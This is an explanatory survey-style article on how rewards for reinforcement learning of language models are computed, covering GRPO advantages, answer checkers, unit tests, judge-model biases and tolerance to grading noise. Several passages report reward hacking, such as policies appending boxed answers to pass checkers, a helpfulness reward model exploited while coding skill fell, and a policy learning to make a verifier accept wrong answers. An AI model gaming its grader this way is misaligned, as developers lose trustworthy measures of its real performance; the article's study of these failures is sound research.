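# Judge-free and judge-model rewards for training language and multimodal models: costs, biases and when an external grader is still needed

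## How a training reward is computed, and who does the grading

Reinforcement learning improves a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers apply it to language models, and to multimodal models that also read images, after a much longer first stage in which the model learns to predict text. The policy is the model being trained, and the reward is the score its answer receives. The reward can come from a program that compares the final answer with a stored correct one, from a second model that judges the answer, or from training software that computes a score from the policy's own outputs without an outside check. These sources make different mistakes, some of which a policy can learn to exploit, and they need different amounts of computing time.

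### The training loop

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question therefore gives different answers on different draws, some better than others, and training makes use of that spread. One round goes like this:

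1. The software picks a batch of questions and samples several complete answers to each from the current policy. Each complete answer is a rollout.
2. A grader gives every rollout a reward, often simply 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
3. An algorithm turns the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse a rollout did than some baseline.
4. An update to the policy's parameters makes the tokens of rollouts with positive advantages likelier and those of rollouts with negative advantages less likely. The next round samples from the changed policy.

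*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the update direction as the average, over sampled answers, of $\hat{A}(q,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid q)$. Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid q)$ is the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to answer $a$ on question $q$, and $\hat{A}$ is the advantage. The advantage multiplies the gradient, so its sign determines whether the answer becomes more or less likely, and its size determines by how much.

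*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions and graded 16 answers to each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. An answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long at first and 65,536 later. People could not have read all of these answers, so the grading had to be automatic. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

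An advantage needs a baseline, and the older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets it from a second network. This value model learns to predict the reward, and it is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model and compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

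$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation.

In a group of eight answers, each given a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong, a single right answer makes the mean 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.331. Its normalized reward is (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about 2.65, and the other seven get −0.38 each. If six answers are right, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each right answer gets about 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. A single right answer to a hard question therefore moves the policy more than four times as strongly as one of six right answers to an easier question. In general, when a fraction $p$ of the group is right, each right answer gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$.

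If all eight answers have the same reward, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which uses DAPO for mathematics, states that each group must contain at least one correct and at least one incorrect answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, describes another variant, Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. Without that division, the rewarded answers in the example above would get 0.875 and 0.25.

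GRPO also limits how far the policy can move. It clips the ratio between an answer's new and old probability, so that pushing the ratio past a set limit brings no further gain. A separate penalty grows as the policy drifts from a saved copy of itself. (The literature calls this copy the reference policy; it has nothing to do with reference answers.)

The advantage formula is the same wherever the rewards come from. *DeepSeekMath* scored 64 answers per question with a learned reward model, whose training data was based on a correctness rule. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used the same formula with fixed rules and no reward model. The answers the policy learns to favor depend on the rewards $r_i$, and therefore on the grader.

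### Two ingredients of a grade

The main types of reward combine a choice of what to compare the answer with and a choice of what does the grading. The answer can be compared with a reference answer stored with the question, a rubric (a list of written criteria) or the policy's other answers to the same question, or it can be graded without a comparison. The grader can be a fixed rule, a judge model or the policy itself.

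| Compared with | A fixed rule compares | A judge model compares | The policy itself compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer or tests | Answer checker; unit tests for code; overlap of an image mask with the true mask | Judge that reads the answer beside the reference | Probability that the policy gives to the reference answer |
| Rubric or other written criteria | Small program for each constraint, such as a length limit | Rubric judge | Policy prompted to score its own answers |
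| Other answers to the same question | Majority vote on the final answer | Judge that ranks the answers against one another | (no common method) |
| Nothing | Format check | Reward model trained on human preferences; other reference-free judges | Policy's confidence in its own answer |

A judge-free reward needs no separate judge model. The term covers every method in the fixed-rule and policy columns, whether or not the method uses a reference answer.

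Rewards that rely on a reference usually come from an answer checker. For a school mathematics problem, the checker extracts the last number in the response and compares it with the stored answer. For code, it runs the submitted code against a set of tests. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, describes an image task in which a model marks out an object in a picture. The model earns a reward of 1 if the overlap between the marked region and the true region, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, reaches 0.9. Gupta and Joshi describe two methods, VeriFree and RLPR, that use a reference answer without a checker. The policy reasons first, and the reward is then based on the probability it assigns to the reference answer.

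Other judge-free methods use no reference answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into two families. Ensemble-based rewards use agreement between samples. TTRL, for example, treats the most frequent final answer among the rollouts as correct and rewards every rollout that reached it. Certainty-based rewards use the policy's probabilities. One such reward, self-certainty, measures how far the next-token distribution is from uniform, averaged over the answer. Agreement and confidence are useful only to the extent that they correlate with correctness, and nothing outside the policy tests whether they do. In the paper's experiments, such rewards helped at first and later led to collapse.

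A training run with a "judge-free" reward does not have to host a second model for grading, but the reward may or may not rely on something outside the policy to determine what is correct. Judge models also differ in whether they have a reference answer. When DeepSeek selected reasoning examples for a supervised stage of R1's training, it gave another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, the question, the reference answer and the answer under review, and asked for an analysis and a verdict of correct or incorrect. A judge without a reference has only the question and the answer under review, so grading an answer to a hard problem requires nearly solving the problem.

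Some rewards fit the table less neatly. The tests that check code may come from a model. For several thousand competitive programming problems, DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generate test cases, then removed the cases that known correct solutions failed and kept those that exposed faults in incorrect ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* also includes among checkable rewards one that equals 1 when an image's CLIP similarity passes a threshold. The threshold is fixed, but CLIP is a trained network that scores how well an image matches a text, so its errors affect the reward. A policy that grades its own answers in writing is also hard to place. It needs no second model, but it reads and assesses answers as a judge model does. Yang and colleagues treat such self-trained evaluators as boundary cases because many still depend on human-written prompts or judging formats.

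Automatic grading does not remove human work either. Yang and colleagues point out that once the answer is on file, a checker can score any number of rollouts on a question without more human work, but each new question needs a new answer or test suite. These are expensive to produce in expert fields, and open-ended writing may have no single answer to store. Developers therefore have a reason to use rubrics, judges and self-generated rewards even where they trust a checker more.

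### From learned preferences to checkable answers

Learned reward models came before today's checkable rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on goals that are hard to write as a formula, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Having a person grade everything would have been impractical, since the agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The researchers instead asked people to compare pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and trained a network to predict their choices. If the network gives the clips total scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is $e^{r_1}/(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$, known as the Bradley-Terry model. The network's score then served as the reward, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. The researchers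 already knew that an agent could exploit weaknesses in the learned reward, and found that collecting new comparisons during training prevented this.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text. Its summarizers, trained on 60,000 comparisons, copied whole sentences from the source. People rated the summaries highly, but the team suspected that the policy was exploiting simple heuristics the raters relied on. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) turned the procedure into a general recipe for training assistants. Contractors rank outputs, a reward model learns to predict the rankings, and PPO trains the policy on the reward model's score. Raters preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter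 GPT-3.

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) kept the training objective of this recipe but replaced the reward model with a verification function, which gives a reward of 10 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. They called the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Earlier projects had done something similar for mathematics alone; *Tülu 3* applied it to about 30,000 prompts, half mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that a program can check. The gains were modest. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%. Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward, but this did worse on GSM8K than the verifiable reward alone and seemed to add noise to the average over all their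 tests.

DeepSeek then used rule-based rewards at a much larger scale. It said it kept learned reward models out of reasoning training because it had observed that they are prone to reward hacking, where the policy earns more reward without doing the intended task better, and because retraining them takes a lot of compute and complicates the pipeline. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) adds that learned reward models had shown limited ability to improve performance on hard reasoning problems.

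*DeepSeek-R1* documents a case of reward hacking in which the score from a helpfulness reward model kept rising during training while the policy's performance on programming contests fell. This supports the general worry about learned rewards, though the evidence is one training curve and the reward model was not grading mathematics. DeepSeek still trained the final R1 model against two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because no rule could score those qualities. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because it had found that longer exposure could lead to hacking.

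### False positives and false negatives

A grader can reward a wrong answer, which is a false positive, or fail to reward a right one, which is a false negative. Gupta and Joshi cite false positives from judge models that approved a response consisting of a single colon. A checker that compares strings of characters may produce a false negative if the stored answer is "1/2" and the policy writes "0.5". The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that a grader rewards, and the false-negative rate is the share of right answers that it doesn't reward. According to Gupta and Joshi, answer-matching rules tend to produce false negatives and generative judges tend to produce false positives, with exceptions in both cases.

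Both definitions depend on what counts as correct. In most training runs on mathematics, only the final answer matters. If a developer also wants valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive, which an ordinary answer checker cannot detect.

In GRPO, a single grading error can change the update for a whole group of answers. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and the grader accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65, the largest value possible in a group of eight with rewards of 0 and 1, and the update makes it more likely. If only one answer is right and the grader rejects it, all eight rewards are zero, so the group has no effect and the policy misses a rare success on a hard question. A false negative does more direct damage on an easy question. If all eight answers are right and the grader rejects one because of its notation, that answer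 gets −2.65 and the other seven get 0.38 each, so the policy learns to avoid the notation.

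## Answer checkers: what they miss, and how much random error training tolerates

An answer checker extracts the final answer, rewrites it in a standard form, and compares it with the reference. Any of these steps can cause it to reject a correct answer.

### How a checker reaches a verdict

The prompt usually tells the model to put its final answer inside the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`, and the checker extracts what is in the box. A correct answer outside the box earns no reward. Gupta and Joshi note that the extraction rule alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points, and that policies have learned to append a box to pass.

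Normalization then removes differences that have no mathematical meaning, such as extra spaces or `\dfrac` where the reference has `\frac`, which prints the same fraction but can make it smaller.

Some answer checkers compare only strings, while others also compare values. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audited a cascade that compares the two strings, then the two numbers, and finally passes both expressions to SymPy, a computer algebra library. The numerical step allows a relative difference of 0.0001, so it accepts $n+1$ in place of a reference answer $n$ when $n$ is 10,000 or more. In the audit, the cascade rejected every off-by-one answer it judged for reference answers below 10,000 and accepted every one for reference answers at or above it.

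Xin tested the checkers by pairing 4,990 reference answers with rewrites that cannot change their meaning, so every rejection was certain to be a mistake. The test used no model's answers. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them were settings of the same library, Hugging Face's Math-Verify, yet they disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. Under the library's default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. For example, the checker accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction followed by a period. The SymPy cascade never rejected a rewrite it could judge, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites. A training run that gives those answers no reward treats them as wrong.

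These percentages show that many rejections come from trivial string handling, which is easy to fix, and that two teams using "the same" checker may be training on different rewards. They are not the error rates a training run would see, because models produce stray periods and line breaks less often than the audit did.

### Error rates on model answers

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three common checkers on answers written by models. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets, sampled answers, and had GPT-4o label each answer right or wrong against the reference. These labels agreed closely with human annotators' labels on 1,000 examples.

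On answers from a strong reasoning model, the checkers' precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) was about 0.99 or higher. Recall (the share of right answers accepted) averaged 0.86 for the simplest checker, which mostly matches strings, and 0.92 to 0.93 for the two that parse LaTeX. The checkers therefore rejected an average of 7% to 14% of right answers, which is their false-negative rate. On general science questions, recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58.

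A checker's false-positive rate depends on its precision, its recall and the share of answers that are right. With a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.9, a checker accepts almost 4% of wrong answers if 80% of all answers are right, but about 0.2% if 20% are right.

Most hand-written rules would also fail to match some of the rejected answers. In one problem, the reference answer was $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose four things from $n$, and the model wrote the equal expression $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$. In another, the checker rejected 45° because the reference was $\pi/4$. A rule could safely accept that answer only if it took into account that the question asks for an angle. Huang and colleagues also found that recall drops as the answering model gets stronger, because stronger models solve problems whose answers are harder to match. An error rate measured before training may therefore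 underestimate the rate at the end.

A larger audit, *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), examined only rejected answers. It sampled four responses to each of the more than 250,000 problems in Big-Math and kept the 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer and that a rule-based checker had marked wrong. Two language models re-graded them, and 38.5% were counted as right because both models accepted them. A manual review of 200 of these found one grading mistake. The most common cause of wrong rejections was a difference in language, for example when the answer or the reference contained words, followed by differences in formatting and notation.

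The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were wrong, so it isn't the false-negative rate, which is the share of right answers that were rejected. Four answers to each of 250,000 problems make about a million answers. If the checker wrongly rejected 87,000 of these and accepted most of the rest, it rejected very roughly a tenth of the right answers, which is close to what Huang and colleagues measured.

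Many questions never reach a checker because their answers do not suit one. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that 60.3% of the mathematics problems in their exam data, and 45.4% of the questions in other subjects, had a single numerical answer that rules can verify. Their mathematics reference answers averaged 34 to 54 words, depending on school level, compared with one word in GSM8K. Keeping only the easily checked questions makes the reward reliable but narrows the training set. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* found that the choice between a rule and a strong model as verifier matters most when answers are hard to verify.

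No checker can make up for a wrong reference answer. Gupta and Joshi cite studies that found errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of graded reasoning steps.

### Unit tests err in the other direction

A test suite runs the program, so notation hardly matters, but a wrong program can pass because the tests cover only some inputs. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that public code tests flag 82% to 91% of incorrect programs, a false-positive rate of 9% to 18%. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles graded by checking constraints, the checks caught only 35% to 56% of wrong answers.

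The studies that Gupta and Joshi survey show that limited tests accept wrong code, but how often is less clear. When researchers expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, measured success rates fell by as much as 19% to 29%. The original tests of another set, MBPP, accepted 15.3% of samples that extended tests rejected, but inspection showed that only about half of those samples were wrong. Tests can also be too strict. Of the repair tests that language models wrote for code tasks, 61.9% were defective and rejected the known correct fix.

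False positives of this sort don't always do much harm. In one comparison from the survey, incomplete MBPP tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on held-out problems barely changed. The policy had evidently not learned to write more incorrect programs that pass the tests.

### Why random errors shrink the signal

Suppose that a grader's errors depend only on whether the answer is right. Call the false-positive rate $\rho^+$ and the false-negative rate $\rho^-$. A right answer then earns an expected reward of $1-\rho^-$ and a wrong one $\rho^+$. With $r^*$ for the reward a perfect grader would give, 1 or 0, both cases fit in one line:

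$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward. If a fraction $p$ of the answers is right, the expected mean is $\rho^+ + Jp$, and subtracting it leaves, on average, $J(1-p)$ for a right answer and $-Jp$ for a wrong one. A perfect grader ($J=1$) would leave $1-p$ and $-p$. The constant $\rho^+$ cancels, so random errors only multiply the expected signal by $J$, and its direction stays the same as long as $J$ is positive. At $J=0$ the grader rewards right and wrong answers equally often, and below zero it rewards wrong answers more often.

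In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured two graders on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. Gupta and Joshi report the error rates. A rule checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, so $J = 1 - 0 - 0.104$, or about 0.90. A language model used as a verifier had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, so $J$ was about 0.50. Both would push the policy in the right direction on average, the second a little over half as strongly as the first.

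That is exact for variants such as Dr. GRPO that do not divide by the standard deviation. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what the division does. The expected gap between a right and a wrong answer's advantage becomes $J/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q = \rho^+ + Jp$ is the share of answers that get a reward. Putting the two MATH-500 graders into this formula gives the following gaps:

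| Share of answers that are right | Perfect grader | Rule checker | Model verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 3.14 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.02 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 2.27 | 1.23 |

The rule checker loses little of the training signal on hard questions but about a third of it on easy ones, where most answers in a group are correct and the correct answers it rejects stand out. The model verifier does worst on hard questions. If 10 out of 100 answers are correct, it rewards about 8 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. The average update still points in the right direction, even though most rewarded answers are wrong, because a correct answer is more likely to be rewarded (84%) than a wrong one (34%).

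Rad and colleagues then followed the share $w$ of wrong answers to a question through training. In their simplest model it changes at the rate

$$\dot w = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\;w^2(1-w)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right apart from $J$ and the minus sign is positive, so the sign of $J$ alone decides whether wrong answers die out or take over. The paper sums this up as "rate, not fate": as long as $J$ is above zero, noise delays the outcome without changing it, and at $J=0.5$ training needs roughly twice the steps.

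The factor of two is a rule of thumb, and the paper's formulas for late training are less favorable. With a perfect checker, the share of wrong answers eventually falls as $1/t^2$, where $t$ is training time. With any false negatives, it falls only as $1/t$, because occasional rejections keep disturbing groups in which every answer is right. By those formulas, training with a checker that rejects 10% of right answers would take about 1.7 times as long as with a perfect one to bring wrong answers down to 1%, and more than five times as long to reach 0.1%.

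The derivation assumes that errors are random, so it does not cover errors tied to a phrase or format that the policy can learn to produce.

### Experiments with flipped rewards

Researchers test the theory by deliberately corrupting a reliable checker's rewards. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family to write Python, with noise levels on both sides of $J=0$. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. The survey by Gupta and Joshi gives final scores at $J=0.3$: 16.0 for runs in which most errors were false negatives, 14.6 for runs in which most were false positives, and 20.8 for clean training. The table above would suggest this extra damage from false positives for a model that gets most problems wrong. With training limited to two passes over the data, the delay from noise also left both kinds of noisy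 run below the clean one.

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, 2025) tested tolerance to error by flipping the rewards for a chosen share of questions, so that every right answer to those questions got 0 and every wrong one got 1. The figures here again come from the survey. With 40% of questions flipped, which gives $J = 1 - 0.4 - 0.4 = 0.2$, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. At 50% flipped, where $J$ is zero, the model learned nothing, as the theory predicts. But Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flipped, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

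Other experiments in the survey found much larger losses from less noise. Plesner and colleagues, training on code, could flip up to 15% of whole groups and keep the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, but flipping 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. GRPO's arithmetic probably explains the difference. If noise flips a whole group of eight right answers, all eight rewards are still equal and the group has no effect. If each answer instead has a 10% chance of being flipped, at least one flips in 57% of such groups, which can then produce strong updates when they should have produced none. A lone flipped answer, for example, gets the −2.65 advantage from the earlier example.

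Real checkers probably lie between the two cases. Gupta and Joshi cite a measured correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to one question, though shared difficulty may account for part of it.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* reports the widest spread of losses from independent random flips, from 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model. Unlike Rad's idealized setting, its runs made a fixed number of passes over the data, so a model slowed by the flips could not catch up later. They also included the penalty that ties the policy to its starting point, which makes the outcome depend on $J$. The flips weaken the pull toward right answers but not the pull toward the starting policy, so the two balance at a lower accuracy, and longer training does not remove that gap. The runs also left out GRPO's clipping. Restoring it in a short test raised the noisy score by about 6 points,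 so part of the reported loss may be due to the set-up.

More compute does not clearly help either. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K with injected errors and varied the number of rollouts per question. The accuracy gap persisted even when the number of rollouts rose substantially. This is weaker evidence against "rate, not fate" than it looks, because that theory predicts recovery with more training steps, and extra rollouts only give a steadier estimate of the same weakened signal.

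Model family is the hardest condition to account for. The survey describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from entirely random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones, while Llama models gained little or got worse. One proposed explanation is contamination, because when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, that Qwen model could complete 54.6% of them and a Llama model only 3.8%. Researchers still dispute the cause, but whatever it is, a Qwen model's high score on MATH-500 under heavy noise is poor evidence that noise is harmless. This caveat applies to Lv's result, and 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model.

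Random flips are also less harmful than errors that match the model's own mistakes. In one study that replaced reference answers with wrong answers the model tended to give, average accuracy over five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points at 10% noise and by 9.8 points with every label wrong. The policy already produces those answers often, so the checker keeps rewarding them, and $J$ is effectively negative on the affected questions.

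### Correcting the reward or re-checking rejections

If the error rates are known, training can undo their average effect by replacing each observed reward with $(\tilde r - \rho^+)/J$, whose expected value is exactly $r^*$. Dividing by $J$ makes the reward noisier, and much noisier when $J$ is small. GRPO's normalization cancels this shift and rescaling, so the correction has to be applied after normalization. Cai and colleagues also propose a version that needs only the false-negative rate, which they estimate by sending about 10% of the checker's rejections to a small model. With real graders, it gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over the plain rule reward, according to Gupta and Joshi, but it failed on the wrong references drawn from the model's own mistakes.

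A more direct remedy is to check rejected answers a second time. Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to decide from the question, the reference and a rejected answer whether the rejection was a mistake. It never sees accepted answers, so it can only add acceptances. On MATH-500, accepting every right answer that the rule checker rejected would raise $J$ by 10.4 points, but if the second check also accepted more than 10.4% of the wrong answers, $J$ would end up lower than before. The model verifier measured on the same problems has a false-positive rate of 33.6%, far above that limit. Xu and colleagues do not report TinyV's own false-positive rate, as Gupta and Joshi point out.

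In training, TinyV raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score over four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5%, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's from 57.2% to 60.0%. Nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's gain came from HardVerify-Math, a benchmark the team built from questions with hard-to-check answers, where its score rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. Its average over the other three benchmarks changed by 0.2 points. The training questions were ones on which the rule checker was known to have failed. The team graded the other three benchmarks with that same checker, which could hide some improvement.

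This pattern suggests that an average $J$ of 0.90 is misleading for a rule checker. Its false negatives concentrate on questions whose answers it cannot parse. $J$ may be close to zero on those questions and close to one on the rest. Early in training on hard problems, the rule checker found no right answer for 50% of questions, whereas the language-model graders found none for 35%. So for 15% of all questions, the policy had succeeded at least once but got no credit.

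Huang and colleagues tested a hybrid of the same design, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, not fine-tuned for verification, rechecked answers that Hugging Face's checker rejected. Recall rose by about 3 points, and precision stayed near 0.98. After training on competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3% over six benchmarks, against 55.0% with the rule checker alone. On general science, where the checker's recall was only 0.47, a hybrid with a different second-stage model raised the trained policy's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, from 41.4% to 45.0%. A second-stage model that the team fine-tuned to verify more accurately did worse in both settings, because the policy learned to make it accept wrong answers.

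## How judge models grade, and the errors they make

A judge model can read notation that an answer checker cannot parse, and it can grade essays, which a checker has nothing to compare with. But the judge is also a language model, and its verdict can change with things unrelated to quality, such as which of two answers comes first in the prompt.

### What goes in and what comes out

| Judge | Reads | Returns | Usual reward |
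|---|---|---|---|
| With a reference | Question, reference answer, answer | Correct or incorrect | 1 or 0 |
| Without a reference | Question, answer | Correct or incorrect, or a score such as 1 to 5 | 1 or 0, or the score |
| Rubric | Question, answer, written criteria | A verdict on each criterion | Weighted share of criteria met |
| Pairwise or group | Question, two or more answers | The better answer, or an order from best to worst | Share of comparisons won, or a value set by rank |

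Most judges write some reasoning first and then a verdict in a fixed format, which the training software extracts. The software needs a default score for when a judge reaches its output limit before giving a verdict. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scored such cases as 0.5, halfway between acceptance and rejection.

A rubric judge's verdicts on the separate criteria have to be combined into one reward. A common choice is the weighted fraction of criteria met, $\sum_k w_k v_k / \sum_k w_k$, where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $v_k$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. For example, an answer that meets criteria with weights 5 and 2 but misses one with weight 3 gets a reward of 0.7.

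A pairwise judge's verdict is only a letter. *TrustJudge* (2025) prompts the judge to write a short comparison followed by A, B, or C for a tie, and to ignore the order and length of the answers. Such instructions are not enough to prevent bias. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used a prompt that warned against bias, but all nine judges still leaned toward the first answer.

For a finer number than win or loss, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used the probabilities that the judge gave to the tokens "A" and "B":

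$$\text{score}_A = \frac{p(A)}{p(A)+p(B)}$$

If the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.2, the first answer scores 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The answers were then swapped and each answer's two scores averaged, which largely cancels a steady preference for one position.

The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly with the number of answers. Eight answers form 28 pairs and sixteen form 120, and grading each pair in both orders doubles the calls. *GreekBarBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal reasoning, grades each answer separately for this reason. A comparison also doesn't show whether the better answer is correct. If all eight answers in a GRPO group are wrong, the group has no effect on training under an answer checker. But a judge that ranks them gives the most convincing one the highest reward, and the update makes that answer more likely.

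Most judges are too lenient, like the model verifier on MATH-500, but some are too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's legal answers with those of human raters. The judge accepted 3% of the answers that the raters considered wrong and rejected 15% of those they considered right, for example when an answer was accurate but lacked detail. Its $J$ was therefore about 0.82. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, was even stricter in a test that Gupta and Joshi cite, with 2.0% false positives and 39.2% false negatives. Its $J$ was 0.59, not much better than the MATH-500 verifier's 0.50.

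### Biases that have nothing to do with correctness

Position bias is the easiest bias to measure, because swapping two answers cannot change which one is better. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. The judges saw each pair in both orders and could not declare a tie, so a judge that picked the same position both times contradicted itself. GPT-OSS-120b did this on up to about a quarter of pairs in its better layout, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did it on as many as 53%, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

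The summaries in this test were near-paraphrases of about the same length. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when two texts differ little in other ways. The favored position was usually the one next to the article, which was the first summary if the article came before them and the second if it came after. Adding a tie option and a reflection step reduced order-dependent verdicts by 44% to 65%. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, also describes position bias as strongest when the answers are close in quality.

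*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons with expert human verdicts. It measured position bias as the gap between the first answer's share of wins and one half. The gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model. Because this measure is an average, it can miss a judge that favors the first answer on some pairs and the second on others. Rerunning the same prompt does not expose position bias either. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts each time, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992.

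The bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 0.041 on MT-Bench, but on summaries *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 cases in which the order affected this model's verdict, and in 794 of them it picked the second text both times. When a judge scores one answer at a time, its prompt still lists the possible scores in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats the effect of this order as another form of position bias and tests whether grading the answer several times, with each score appearing equally often in each place, reduces it.

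A judge can mistake length for quality because the two often go together. In the *Guardian* experiment, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons when lengths were uncontrolled. When Zarei and colleagues held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the average gap between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about one, and the longer summary won 57%.

Norman and colleagues found almost no length effect on MT-Bench, where the correlation between length difference and verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, compared with about 0.25 for the uncontrolled summaries. They used a single prompt and warn against generalizing from it. The tasks also differ, since a longer summary of an article can include more of its facts. Neither correlation shows whether the judges preferred length itself or the quality that comes with it, so some of the 74% may reflect good judgment.

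Judges can also favor their own style. Wataoka and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with people's on pairs that included one of GPT-4's own answers. GPT-4's verdict matched theirs 94.5% of the time when people preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. The proposed explanation is that judges favor familiar text. Most of the open models in the study favored text with low perplexity, meaning text that was easy for them to predict, and several did so more strongly than people. For most of these models, it made little difference whether they had written the text. Wataoka and colleagues could not measure perplexity for GPT-4, which had the largest bias, so the explanation is untested on that model.

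Some apparent self-preference is incompetence, since a judge that cannot solve a problem may pick its own wrong answer after failing to detect the error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this and found that only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant, though these accounted for 89.6% of the total self-preference. Using a different model as judge may not remove the bias, because *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favor models from their own family, including when they score with a rubric.

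Finally, a judge may accept whatever an answer asserts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tried asking a judge to solve each mathematics problem before grading an answer to it, but in many cases the judge's solution contained exactly the same mistake as the answer. The paper instead had the judge solve the problem in a separate prompt, without seeing the answer, and then use that solution as a reference for grading.

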